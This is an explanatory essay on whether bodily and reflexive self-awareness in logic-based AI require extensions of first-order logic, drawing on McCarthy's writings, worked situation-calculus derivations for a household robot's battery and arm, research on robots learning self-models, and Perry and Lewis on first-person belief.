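# Which kinds of self-awareness need an extension of logic

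## What is being divided, and what counts as an extension of logic?

In artificial intelligence, self-awareness means information that a system has about itself. Some of this information concerns hardware, such as the charge in a battery or the angle of a joint, and some concerns what the system knows, believes or fails to know. Logic-based AI stores a program's knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and has the program act on what it deduces from them. Such a program can represent its battery's charge in much the same way as any other fact about the world, but it may need an extension of the logic to handle sentences about what it knows.

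Take a household robot with a battery gauge, an arm with two joints (a shoulder and an elbow) and a telephone directory in its memory. The directory has an entry for Mary and none for Mike. The robot might report any of the following:

- My battery is low.
- My elbow is bent at 45 degrees.
- I know Mary's number.
- I do not know Mike's number.

The reports about the battery and the elbow express *bodily self-awareness*, information a system has about its own physical condition. The reports about Mary and Mike express *reflexive self-awareness*, information a system has about its own knowledge, beliefs or ignorance. The bodily reports come from sensors, but no sensor measures ignorance. If the robot searches the directory for Mike and finds nothing, it may still be wrong to conclude that it doesn't know his number, because its memory may also hold the facts that Mike lives with Mary and that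 they share a line.

### Where the division comes from

The idea that these reports make different demands on logic goes back to John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who founded the logic-based approach. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) asked what a system should know about its own state of mind and what internal notation it should use for its knowledge. They considered modal operators, expressions such as "knows that" that attach to a whole sentence, but left it "undecided" whether the notation had to include them.

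McCarthy's main paper on the subject, *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy 1995), began as a lecture in the spring of 1995, and he revised it until July 2002. He defined consciousness of self as a program's having certain facts about "its own mental processes and state of mind", which excludes facts about physical parts such as batteries and elbows. He wrote that a robot will often have to conclude that its memory does not settle a question and that it must look elsewhere. The paper's later abstract defines introspective knowledge: information is conscious if the system can observe it, and observing it produces further conscious knowledge about it.

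The line is clearest in McCarthy's *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a July 1995 book review answering the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that no computer program could have understanding. McCarthy lists what a logical robot ought to be able to observe. One entry covers its body, the positions of its effectors (the parts it moves) and the state of its power supply, and he mentions no difficulty with these. The next entry is a telephone number. If the robot has the number or a way of finding it, McCarthy expects "straightforward logical deduction" to be enough to show this. But concluding that the number is neither in memory nor obtainable by reasoning "requires getting around Gödel's theorem". Every sentence follows from an inconsistent theory, so showing that some sentence does not follow from a theory also shows that the theory is consistent. Gödel proved that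 a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency.

The review puts "I know Mary's number" on the easy side with the battery and only "I do not know Mike's number" on the hard side, so its division is not between body and mind.

Nine years later, the dividing line is in a different place. In his slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, McCarthy (2004) calls battery level and available memory "easy aspects of state". He lists "knowledge and lack of knowledge" separately and doesn't call them easy. He also raises a different problem, that the obvious formula for not knowing Mike's number becomes nonsensical when a term in it is replaced by another term for the same thing. This affects Mary's number as much as Mike's, so the reports about both telephone numbers are now on the hard side.

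McCarthy treated neither version as a settled boundary. The slides end with open questions, including whether self-aware reasoning systems have to deal with the substitution problem and whether self-awareness needs special forms of representation. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) introduces his samples of the kinds of self-awareness as "alas not a classification". He compares awareness of being hot to awareness that the room is hot, and doubts that self-observation needs its own mechanism. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, McCarthy (1997) places hunger in a "gray area" between propositions about the world and propositions about the system's thoughts. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, McCarthy (2006) sees no logical problems in consciousness as long as the thinker does not claim to guarantee answers to questions such as "are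 my thoughts consistent". He says we lack enough of the right predicates. A clean division between bodily awareness that ordinary logic can state and reflexive awareness that it cannot is therefore an interpretation of scattered remarks, not a doctrine McCarthy stated.

### The vocabulary of ordinary logic

"Ordinary logic" here means first-order logic, which has names, functions, predicates, connectives such as "and" and "not", identity, and quantifiers over objects. A *term* names an object. Elbow is a term, and so is Telephone(Mary), which names Mary's telephone number. A *predicate* is used to state something about objects, so Joint(Elbow) means that the elbow is a joint. A *quantifier* is used to generalise, so ∀x (Joint(x) → Moves(x)) means that every joint moves, and ∃x Joint(x) means that there is at least one joint. The logic is called "first-order" because its variables range only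 over objects. To write "for every property" in it, one must first turn properties into objects.

A *model* of a set of sentences is a choice of objects for the names and relations for the predicates that makes all the sentences true. The set *entails* a sentence if that sentence is true in every model of the set. For example, "every joint moves" and "the elbow is a joint" together entail "the elbow moves". The directory alone entails no number for Mike, since his number is 555-0100 in one model of the directory and 555-0101 in another.

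Identity comes with the rule that *equals may replace equals*. If the elbow is the robot's joint number 2, and joint number 2 is bent at 45 degrees, then the elbow is bent at 45 degrees. We hardly notice using this rule, but it fails inside a "knows that" clause.

Charge and angle change over time, so Low(Battery) with no time specified would be true at noon and false an hour later. McCarthy and Hayes dealt with change by treating moments as objects. A *situation* is the state of the world, or of a mind, at a moment. A *fluent* is a property or quantity whose value depends on the situation. The angle of the elbow is a fluent whose value is 45 in situation s₁ and 0 in situation s₂, after the arm has straightened.

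### New operators and new objects

Situations make first-order logic more expressive by adding objects that formulas can refer to, while leaving the connectives, quantifiers and rules of inference unchanged. An *extension of logic*, by contrast, adds to the operators, the semantics or the inference rules. A new predicate is not an extension, because every first-order theory has its own predicates.

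Either route can express "the robot knows that Mary is at home". The modal route adds an operator K that attaches to a sentence. With the ordinary connectives, the truth of the parts determines the truth of the whole, so "not p" is true exactly when p is false. But the truth of p does not determine whether Kp is true, because Mary and Mike may both be at home while the robot knows this only of Mary. The modal route therefore extends the logic, adding a semantic clause that specifies when Kp is true and rules for reasoning with K.

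The alternative is *reification*, which treats a concept or proposition as an object with a name. "Knows" then becomes an ordinary predicate relating the robot to such an object, and the logic remains first-order. McCarthy preferred this approach. In his slides he notes that others advocate modal logic for the telephone problem, and proposes treating concepts as objects instead. He treated theories the same way, writing against Penrose that reasoning about them is "not different in principle from reasoning about other objects". But in one formula of the 2004 notes, McCarthy uses "Aware" as a modal operator and admits that this "may require repair".

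Reification has its own difficulties, because the designer must supply axioms for which concepts exist, what each is a concept of, and which other propositions someone knows if they know a given set. In *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, Schubert (2005) regards the question of which beliefs follow from given beliefs as the crucial one, regardless of whether attitudes are predicates or operators. A designer who stays within first-order logic may only have moved the difficulty from the logic to the axioms.

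Some extensions are needed for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. *Nonmonotonic reasoning* drops this rule, so a robot can assume its arm works and withdraw the assumption when a motor fails. McCarthy expected a robot to reach most of its important beliefs this way. Schubert wants further devices so that an agent can describe itself in something close to natural language. His robot says "Most of my programs are probably bug-free", and first-order logic as he describes it provides for neither "most" nor "probably". But a robot would need the same devices to say that its battery usually lasts the morning, even though that statement isn't about its own reasoning. An extension bears on the division between bodily and reflexive awareness only if the reflexive subject matter requires it.

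### Who needs the extension

"Need" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what the robot needs in order to behave well. If an engineer wires the gauge to a relay that sends the robot to its charger below 20 per cent, the robot recharges on time without containing any sentence about a battery. Similarly, a failed directory search can return a "not found" code that triggers a call to the operator. The robot needs no logic for either behaviour. McCarthy claimed that a robot needs introspective knowledge to operate in the common-sense world, but he was referring to the open range of tasks that people will give it, and a relay handles only the case its engineer foresaw.

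The designer's needs differ from the machine's. In principle, a designer could describe a machine by its complete internal state. But McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that representing one person's knowledge this way might take 2^(10^10) states, and that nobody knows a person well enough to list them anyway. They called a representation *epistemologically adequate* if it can express the facts one actually has. McCarthy (1979) wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is "sometimes necessary to express what is known about its state". To prove that the robot will ring the operator whenever it doesn't know a number, an engineer may well want a logic of knowledge, even if the robot contains only the search routine and the code.

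The robot also has its own internal language, the sentences it stores and reasons with. In McCarthy's slides, the thought that one does not know Mike's number leads to the thought that one will have to look it up. A robot that can have the first thought can combine it with others, for instance that the newer directory is in the hall and that its battery won't last the trip. The case that the robot *itself* needs a logic of knowledge is strongest for this internal language.

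McCarthy wanted a single formalism to serve both as the system's internal language and as an external language for people and other systems. This is a reasonable aim, but it makes it easy to confuse what an engineer needs to describe a robot with what the robot itself needs. The engineer may need an operator for knowledge even if the robot doesn't need one to do its job.

### Monitoring, explaining and explicit self-awareness

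DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a workshop on self-aware computer systems in April 2004. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri observe that many systems already monitor their battery level or free memory, and they wanted to distinguish such cases from the kind of self-awareness worth researching. In their terms, *self-monitoring* means a system checks, evaluates and intervenes in its own internal processes for a purpose. It need not involve general reasoning, and their examples are operating systems and insects. *Self-explanation* means a system can recount and justify its actions and inferences. *Explicit self-awareness* requires a full self-model in a form that the system's general reasoning can use and communicate.

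Schubert draws the same distinctions in nearly the same words. His example of shallow explanation is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from around 1970, which moved blocks in a simulated world and could give reasons for its moves. Schubert thinks it "didn't really understand its own explanations". For explicit self-awareness, he asks for self-knowledge that is easy to examine and interpret, that the agent can display, preferably in ordinary language, and that can be used in the same inferences as everything else the agent knows.

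The relay on the household robot is self-monitoring. If the robot also keeps a log and can play back "went to the charger because charge was at 18 per cent", it has a little self-explanation. It has some explicit self-awareness only when it stores the fact about its battery with its facts about stairs and parcels, so that it can work out that this is a bad moment to carry a parcel upstairs. The directory can be graded the same way, and its "not found" code is at the lowest level, self-monitoring, like the relay.

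Self-awareness about the body can also be at the demanding end of this scale. Amir and colleagues borrow McCarthy's example of a fish, which cannot, when it isn't swimming, review how it swam in order to swim better next time. Yet the fish must be registering a good deal about its own body to swim.

Awareness of a low battery therefore seems easy partly because a relay can respond to it. The relay's wiring looks simpler than a sentence about one's own ignorance, but we can't learn anything about logic from that comparison, because the wiring uses none. A fair test compares two sentences, "my battery is low" and "I do not know Mike's number", when both are in the robot's internal language and available to its general reasoning.

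## How can hunger or the position of a limb be stated in ordinary logic?

A bodily fact becomes a first-order sentence once the formula mentions the situation in which the fact obtains. In his notes on self-awareness, McCarthy uses hunger as the example and gives two ways of writing it:

- Hungry(s)
- Holds(Hungry, s)

Both formulas mean that the agent is hungry in situation s. In the first, Hungry is a predicate. In the second, which uses reification on a small scale, Hungry is a term that names a fluent, and the predicate Holds relates that fluent to a situation.

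McCarthy prefers the second form because a variable can then take Hungry as its value, and because the agent can compare Hungry with Thirsty or Bored. Suppose an agent has these three needs and must decide which to deal with first. One rule is enough:

∀f ∀s ((Need(f) ∧ Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬∃g (Need(g) ∧ Holds(g, s) ∧ MoreUrgent(g, f, s))) → Attend(f, s))

The agent should attend to a need if it has that need and no more urgent one. Suppose that in s₁ the agent is hungry and thirsty but not bored, and its thirst is more urgent than its hunger. To conclude Attend(Thirsty, s₁), it must rule out having a need more urgent than thirst. This requires an axiom that there are no needs besides these three, and another that two needs cannot each be more urgent than the other. Both are ordinary first-order sentences. If the designer later adds tiredness, only the list of needs and the facts about urgency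 grow. If Hungry(s), Thirsty(s) and Bored(s) were separate predicates instead, no variable could range over needs, and the designer would have to write out the comparisons need by need.

McCarthy was only "pretty sure" that the formalism should contain an object Hunger as well as Hungry, and he offered Holds(Applies(Hunger, I), s) as one way to use it. He also allowed for Holds(Hungry(I), s), in case an agent has to compare its own hunger with someone else's. The shorter form, Holds(Hungry, s), has no term for the robot itself, and whether the robot needs one is a separate question.

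### From the gauge to the charger

In his review of Penrose, McCarthy describes how such a sentence could lead to an action. He sets aside a part of the robot's memory and calls it the robot's consciousness. The robot can reason only with sentences in this part. Its conclusions also go there, pushing older sentences into the main memory. Some sentences about the robot's surroundings appear there without the robot deciding to look. The robot acts deliberately when it infers that it should do something.

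For the household robot, the chain starts with a number in the battery gauge. Charge is a quantity, so it needs a function, Value(Charge, s), which gives the percentage of charge in situation s. The designer then supplies a threshold rule and an action rule:

- ∀s (Value(Charge, s) < 20 → Holds(LowBattery, s))
- ∀s ((Holds(LowBattery, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Charging, s)) → Should(Recharge, s))

In s₁ the gauge reads 18, and the robot is not on its charger. The derivation runs as follows:

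1. Value(Charge, s₁) = 18, from the gauge.
2. 18 < 20, by arithmetic.
3. Value(Charge, s₁) < 20, from lines 1 and 2, because equals may replace equals.
4. Value(Charge, s₁) < 20 → Holds(LowBattery, s₁), which is the threshold rule applied to s₁.
5. Holds(LowBattery, s₁), from lines 3 and 4.
6. ¬Holds(Charging, s₁), from a contact sensor in the charging socket.
7. (Holds(LowBattery, s₁) ∧ ¬Holds(Charging, s₁)) → Should(Recharge, s₁), which is the action rule applied to s₁.
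8. Should(Recharge, s₁), from lines 5, 6 and 7.

A small program outside the logic watches for sentences of the form Should(a, s), where s is the current situation, and starts the action a. "Should" doesn't need a special logic of obligation here, because it is an ordinary predicate relating an action to a situation and is used only to trigger the motors.

The derivation also contains no operator for knowledge or awareness. Line 5 is about the battery, and the robot is aware that its battery is low because line 5 is in the part of memory it reasons with. It doesn't need a second sentence stating that line 5 is there. McCarthy's formulas often include such a sentence. In his slides, a car named AutoCar1 runs low on fuel and has to ask permission to stop, and the formulas put the low fuel inside an "Aware" clause. That clause is useful to someone describing the car's state of mind, but the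 car itself could get to the same request with two rules like those above, one for asking permission when fuel is low and one for stopping when permission is given.

A relay could also have sent the robot to its charger, but it could not calculate whether the robot had enough charge to deliver a parcel first. Suppose that carrying a parcel upstairs uses 12 percentage points of charge and getting from the top of the stairs to the charger uses another 10. The robot has 18, so it would arrive upstairs with 6 and could not get back. It can work this out by subtraction, using the sentence in line 1 and those two figures. The same subtraction would work for the fuel in a delivery van.

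Charging the battery raises a difficulty for ordinary logic. In the situation calculus, Result(Recharge, s₁) is the situation after the robot has recharged, and an axiom can give the charge there as 100 per cent. But that axiom doesn't imply that the elbow is still at the same angle. The designer must either write axioms for everything that recharging doesn't change or use nonmonotonic reasoning to assume that things stay the same unless something changes them. This is the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Hayes raised in their 1969 paper. It applies equally to a parcel on the hall table while the robot charges, so it gives no reason to treat facts about the robot's body differently from other facts.

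### Where the hand is

The position of a limb is also a quantity. Let the robot's upper arm be 0.30 m long and its forearm 0.25 m, and let both move in one vertical plane. Measure distances from the shoulder, with x pointing forward and y pointing up. In s₁, sensors in the joints supply two sentences:

- Value(ShoulderAngle, s₁) = 30
- Value(ElbowAngle, s₁) = 45

The shoulder angle is the upper arm's angle above the horizontal, in degrees. The elbow angle is how much further the forearm turns upward from the line of the upper arm, so the forearm points 30 + 45 = 75 degrees above the horizontal. For every situation s, the position of the hand satisfies two equations:

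- Value(HandX, s) = 0.30 × cos(Value(ShoulderAngle, s)) + 0.25 × cos(Value(ShoulderAngle, s) + Value(ElbowAngle, s))
- Value(HandY, s) = 0.30 × sin(Value(ShoulderAngle, s)) + 0.25 × sin(Value(ShoulderAngle, s) + Value(ElbowAngle, s))

The robot applies both equations to s₁ and replaces the angles with their values:

- x = 0.30 × cos 30° + 0.25 × cos 75° = 0.2598 + 0.0647 = 0.3245
- y = 0.30 × sin 30° + 0.25 × sin 75° = 0.1500 + 0.2415 = 0.3915

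The hand is therefore at about (0.32, 0.39) m. An engineer could use the same two equations for a crane. The calculation uses names, functions, identity and a universal quantifier over situations. Its only logical steps are applying a general sentence to a particular situation and replacing equals with equals.

The robot can then combine this with facts about other objects. A cup 0.30 m in front of the shoulder and 0.40 m above it is 0.50 m from the shoulder. The arm reaches 0.55 m when straight and 0.05 m when folded back on itself, so the cup is within reach, provided the joints can turn far enough.

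The robot doesn't have to prove from axioms that cos 75° is about 0.2588, since it can call a numerical routine. The reasoning program McCarthy described in 1979 can get new sentences by computing on stored data as well as by inference, and it uses other sentences that describe what the data represent and what its routines do.

A subject can be complicated even if it is first-order. The logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every first-order sentence about addition and multiplication of real numbers. No such procedure exists once the sine function is added, because the points where it is zero can be used to pick out the whole numbers, and Gödel's results then apply. A robot's full theory of trigonometry therefore already leaves some truths unprovable. The robot can still find its hand, because that only requires evaluating the functions at given angles.

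### Being hot and the room being hot

The crane and the delivery van illustrate a claim that McCarthy makes in general terms: "Self-awareness is continuous with other forms of awareness." In first-order logic, the two cases he compares, being hot and the room being hot, can be instances of one rule:

∀x ∀s (Value(Temperature(x), s) > Limit(x) → Holds(Hot(x), s))

If the robot's motor casing counts as hot above 60 °C and the room counts as hot above 28 °C, readings of 65 °C and 31 °C lead by the same steps to Holds(Hot(Casing), s₁) and Holds(Hot(Room), s₁). The two conclusions call for different actions, since leaving the room may solve one problem but not the other. That difference comes from further axioms about casings and rooms.

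McCarthy tentatively holds that self-observation needs no special mechanism ("At present I don't think so"). He adds that a person's boundary is the skin, but the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary, which would make the distinction between self-awareness and other awareness arbitrary too. The household robot's charging dock could count as part of the robot or as furniture, and the formula for the dock's temperature would be the same either way.

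Robotics supplies some support. Kuipers (2005), in *Consciousness*, models a robot as a computational process connected to a world, and he puts the robot's body on the world's side of the connection. Let x be the state of the body, w the state of everything else, u the commands to the motors and z the stream of sensor data. Two equations describe the world's side:

- (ẋ, ẇ) = F(x, w, u)
- z = G(x, w)

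The first equation gives the rate at which body and surroundings change, and the second gives the sensor data they produce. The computational process has access to z and can set u, but F and G are unknown to it, and it has only indirect access to the state of its own body. It gets information about both the elbow and the cup through G. To connect the sensor data with symbols, Kuipers uses *trackers*, processes that keep a symbol attached to the right part of the data as that part moves. On the symbolic side, a tracker behaves as a logical constant with time-dependent predicates, much like the name Elbow and its fluents.

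MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a soft robotic hand that contains no sensors. Its control system relies on a single camera that films the hand as it moves, and the same kind of camera could film a cup.

These cases support McCarthy's claim for the body but not for "I do not know Mike's number", although he states the claim for self-awareness in general. He still thought that some things had to be built. In the same notes he says that a program that keeps track of its own ongoing activities needs a way to interrupt them, which standard hardware already provided, and he expected it to need programming language features "whose nature may be presently unknown". He thought machines would have one advantage over people, because a designer can make every part of a machine's state readable by its program.

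### Wrong readings and late ones

Suppose the gauge reads 18 when the true charge is 26. Every step of the recharge derivation is still valid, but line 1 is false, and the robot goes to its charger for no reason. With the opposite error it runs flat on the stairs. The remedy is to distinguish the reading from the charge. If a working gauge is accurate to within 5 percentage points, the designer can write:

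∀s (Works(Gauge, s) → |Value(Charge, s) − Reading(Gauge, s)| ≤ 5)

A reading of 18 now implies only that the charge is between 13 and 23, so it may or may not be below 20. The robot can handle this without the reflexive thought "I don't know whether my battery is low". The designer can tell it to recharge whenever the reading is below 25, because any reading of 25 or more guarantees a charge of at least 20. The designer has then considered the robot's ignorance in advance, and the robot only has to compare two numbers. Whether the robot always notices a low battery is a separate question, which becomes pressing if the gauge stops working altogether.

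Motors can fail as well as sensors. McCarthy describes a fault in his own house, where it was too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was too cold. In fact a valve had stuck, and the system had no information that it had failed to shut off the hot water. McCarthy wanted a system that would know more about "its own state of health". Such a system needs one sentence for what it commanded and another for what happened, and an inequality between the two is enough to suggest a fault.

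Delay matters more for the arm than for the battery. If the elbow is turning at 90 degrees per second and its reading arrives a tenth of a second late, the elbow has turned another 9 degrees, and the hand is about 4 cm from where the robot's calculation puts it. Because every sentence mentions its situation, the late sentence Value(ElbowAngle, s₁) = 45 remains true of s₁, but the robot would be wrong to use it for the present. The robot can estimate the present angle by adding the speed multiplied by the delay, which gives 45 + 90 × 0.1 = 54 degrees.

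Errors in the joint angles similarly affect the calculated position of the hand. An error of 2 degrees at the elbow moves that position by about 9 mm, and the same error at the shoulder moves it by about 18 mm, because the shoulder swings the whole arm. The corrections make the arithmetic longer, but they have the same form as those for a wall thermometer that is wrong or slow.

### Control without sentences

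Bodies regulate much of their own condition without using sentences. McCarthy's example in the 1979 paper is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He is willing to ascribe three beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. But it does no reasoning and has no beliefs about its beliefs. He adds that the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is "a part of our language, not its". The thermostat works through a *feedback loop*, in which the heating changes the temperature and the temperature switches the heating on or off.

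Mammals control hunger through a much more complicated arrangement of this kind. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and fat cells release the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to the body's fat. Both act on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Ghrelin excites certain neurons there that drive the animal to eat, and leptin inhibits them. As the stomach fills, nerves signal its stretching to the brainstem, and hormones from the gut help to end the meal. These signals vary by degrees, and Holds(Hungry, s) reduces them to a yes or a no. The signals indicate a need for food, which may or may not be the same as feeling hungry.

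An agent can compare its needs without representing them as objects, although McCarthy made hunger an object to allow such comparison. A dehydrated animal eats less because signals of dehydration suppress feeding. This mechanism gives thirst priority without anything like a variable that ranges over needs. Representing needs as objects (reification) is useful to an agent that has to reason about its needs in general or that may acquire new ones.

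The body senses limb position partly through *muscle spindles*, small organs inside a muscle that respond to its length and to how fast it is lengthening. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh, and its spindles fire. Their nerve fibres connect in the spinal cord directly with the neurons that make the same muscle contract, so the leg kicks before the brain is involved. This is the *stretch reflex*. Spindle signals also travel to the brain and contribute to *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are. A spindle responds to the length of a muscle, not to the angle of a joint, so the nervous system has to combine many signals to locate a hand. It somehow does what the two equations do for the robot, though no one wrote the equations down for it. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, give sensing one's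 own body a role in supporting self-awareness in general.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

The household robot's equations came from its designer, who knew the lengths of its arm. A robot can also learn such a model. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, without programming in how its parts fitted together. The robot made movements, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It then used the best one to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

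A robot can also adapt to damage by searching directly for movements that work. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts this with self-modelling, which needs many observations but can cope with very large changes in how the robot moves.

Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the tilt sensors with one ordinary colour camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, February 2025). They used two arms with four joints each. An arm moved through its range in steps of 9 degrees while the camera, a metre away, took pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. This produced 12,000 pairs of joint angles and images, and the researchers kept 2,000 for testing. The resulting neural networks take up 333 kilobytes. Given the four joint angles and a point in space, they estimate whether the arm occupies that point and whether the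 camera can see it there. The researchers trained them by drawing the arm's predicted silhouette and reducing its difference from the real one.

To find the hand, the program tests many points with a version of the model trained only on the hand, then averages the points that the hand occupies. To reach a target, it adjusts the joint angles step by step until the predicted hand is close enough. One of the arms used this method to follow a spiral. It also planned a path round obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied. When the researchers then swapped in a bent part to imitate damage, the model's predictions no longer matched the camera's images. Training the model further on new images made its predictions match again.

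The model is narrower than the study's ultimate aim, which Columbia Engineering describes as giving robots an ability "to imagine themselves". Hu and colleagues describe their method as working without prior kinematics (the geometry of how the joints move the arm), but they built the rotations of the first two joints into it as matrices, so the networks had to learn only the other two. They measured accuracy on flat images because they had no direct measurement of the arm's shape in space. The arms were black and blue against a plain background, which made them easy to pick out. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tests the same method with noise and clutter, and adds a step that cleans up the images.

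A robot first has to identify its own body when others are in view. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, used a humanoid with 29 joints. Their program learned which of two outlines in a camera image matched the current joint angles, without labels identifying the robot. It chose correctly in 99.69 per cent of test frames when the other body was a person, and in 99.50 per cent of simulated frames when it was an identical robot. They then used the selected outlines to train a model of the space the robot's body occupies. The robot brought its hand within the required 100 mm of a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts to touch it.

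Chen and colleagues state that this model is geometric. It has no physics, so it can't predict whether a posture will make the robot fall, and the researchers had to support the robot from outside while it copied a person's whole-body movements. A model of occupied space may not even give the position of a particular part directly. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) notes this limitation in an earlier system.

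*Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) comes closest to the two equations for the household robot's arm. Its program learns each joint's axis of rotation and combines the rotations in an explicit formula. The researchers specify which joint connects to which, and an external camera measures some hand positions. On a real arm with six joints, the formula predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 mm in 15 test postures, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the arm's nominal model. When the arm actually reached for targets, the learned model was less accurate than the nominal one, missing by a median of 6.0 mm against 4.8 mm on the 12 targets that both could handle.

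The same study also shows why a robot can't judge its body model by how well the model fits its images, which is the same problem as the faulty gauge. Chen and Tan compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes. The models produced images of nearly equal quality, but their average errors in hand position were 34.19 mm and 2.49 mm. Each model could also be used to find joint angles that put the predicted hand within about 0.03 mm of a target, while the real errors were several millimetres with one model and about two with the other. Chen and Tan conclude that the robot needs an independent measurement of where its hand actually went.

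These models mostly contain geometry, such as where the body is for given joint angles and, in Chen and Tan's case, the axes on which it turns. They don't cover charge or temperature, and none includes a sentence such as "my forearm is bent" that a general reasoner could combine with facts about parcels and stairs. Sentences can be added to a learned model, however. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) turns a simulated vehicle's damage, such as a punctured tyre or a broken axle, into descriptions in ordinary English and uses these in learning how the vehicle moves. The simulator keeps a record of the damage, so the vehicle doesn't have to discover it.

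## Does awareness of one's own body already require a concept of "I"?

The sentences the household robot used to decide to go to its charger contain no name for the robot. Holds(LowBattery, s₁) doesn't specify whose battery is low, which was not a problem while the robot had facts about only one battery. Suppose the robot now works in a warehouse with several others. It is standing in loading bay 3 when a radio message arrives: "The robot in bay 3 is low on charge." If the robot doesn't know which bay it is in, it will carry on working or set off to help the robot in bay 3. If its own gauge leads it to conclude "I am low on charge", it goes to the charger, even though this sentence and the radio message can describe the same battery at the same moment.

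One objection to treating bodily awareness as easy is that a list of facts about batteries and bays, however long, might leave out the one that makes a robot move. Philosophers call this missing knowledge *first-person* or *de se* knowledge, which is knowledge about oneself as oneself and not merely about someone who happens to be oneself.

### The trail of sugar and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. Perry was that shopper. He already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he kept walking until he came to believe "I am making a mess". Then he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

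"I" is an *indexical*, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, or where or when. Perry tries to explain, without using "I", why he stopped. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains this only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A longer description, such as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, has the same problem. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, his belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, but his belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true.

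A belief about the right person, under no particular description, is not enough to make Perry check his own sack. He shows this by imagining mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees a man with a leaking sack, points at him and truly says, "He is making a mess." The man is Perry, so Perry now has a belief about Perry, but he would walk faster to catch the man.

Perry concludes that we have to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are each ready to say "I am making a mess" have beliefs about different people, but they share a belief state that leads each of them to look in their own cart. Similarly, every robot in the warehouse could run the same program and store the same sentence, Holds(LowBattery, s₁), but each would go to the charger because its own battery is low.

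"Now" raises the same problem. Perry's professor believes all morning that his meeting starts at noon, but at noon he stays in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now. Likewise, the household robot's conclusion Should(Recharge, s₁) starts the motors only because a program outside the logic treats s₁ as the current situation.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. His argument runs as follows:

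1. Each god knows exactly which possible world they inhabit, a possible world being a complete way things could be.
2. Each therefore knows every true proposition, because Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds.
3. Neither god knows which of the two he is.
4. A god who found out would know more than before, but there is no further proposition for him to learn.
5. Some knowledge is therefore not knowledge of a proposition.

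Lewis thinks that to have this knowledge is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He extends this to all belief, so on his view, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

The argument depends on line 3 being possible, which Lewis mostly takes for granted, and on his definition of a proposition. He does not object to other definitions. Perry, for example, keeps ordinary objects of belief and puts the difference in the believer's state. But Lewis and Perry agree that two believers can accept the same facts, stated without indexicals, and have reason to act differently.

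Lewis also discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac Perry had invented in an earlier paper. Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the building. Lewis thinks the books may eventually tell him who and where he is, but only because he can also see his surroundings. If he reads that exactly one person is in a situation like the one he sees, and that this person is Lingens, he can conclude that he is Lingens. His perception was already first-personal before he read anything. Perhaps a battery gauge gives a robot a similar first-personal starting point.

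### Sensing that has only one subject

Perry doesn't think that sensing one's own body requires an inner "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he complains that many readers took him to be describing a mental language containing such a word. His point was that indexicals are essential for conveying certain information, for example when explaining to a colleague why one is rushing off to a meeting. *Interoception*, the sensing of what goes on inside the body, already gives an animal information about itself, because it responds only to that animal's body. Perry adds that we "all scratch our different backs in the same way". A single design can therefore serve millions of animals without containing a name for any of them.

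Not everyone accepts that Perry found a special problem. Cappelen and Dever wrote a book in 2013 to show that "the entire topic is an illusion", a claim that *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes and rejects. Even if nothing is philosophically special about "I", the robot's designer still has to ensure that a low reading moves the right robot.

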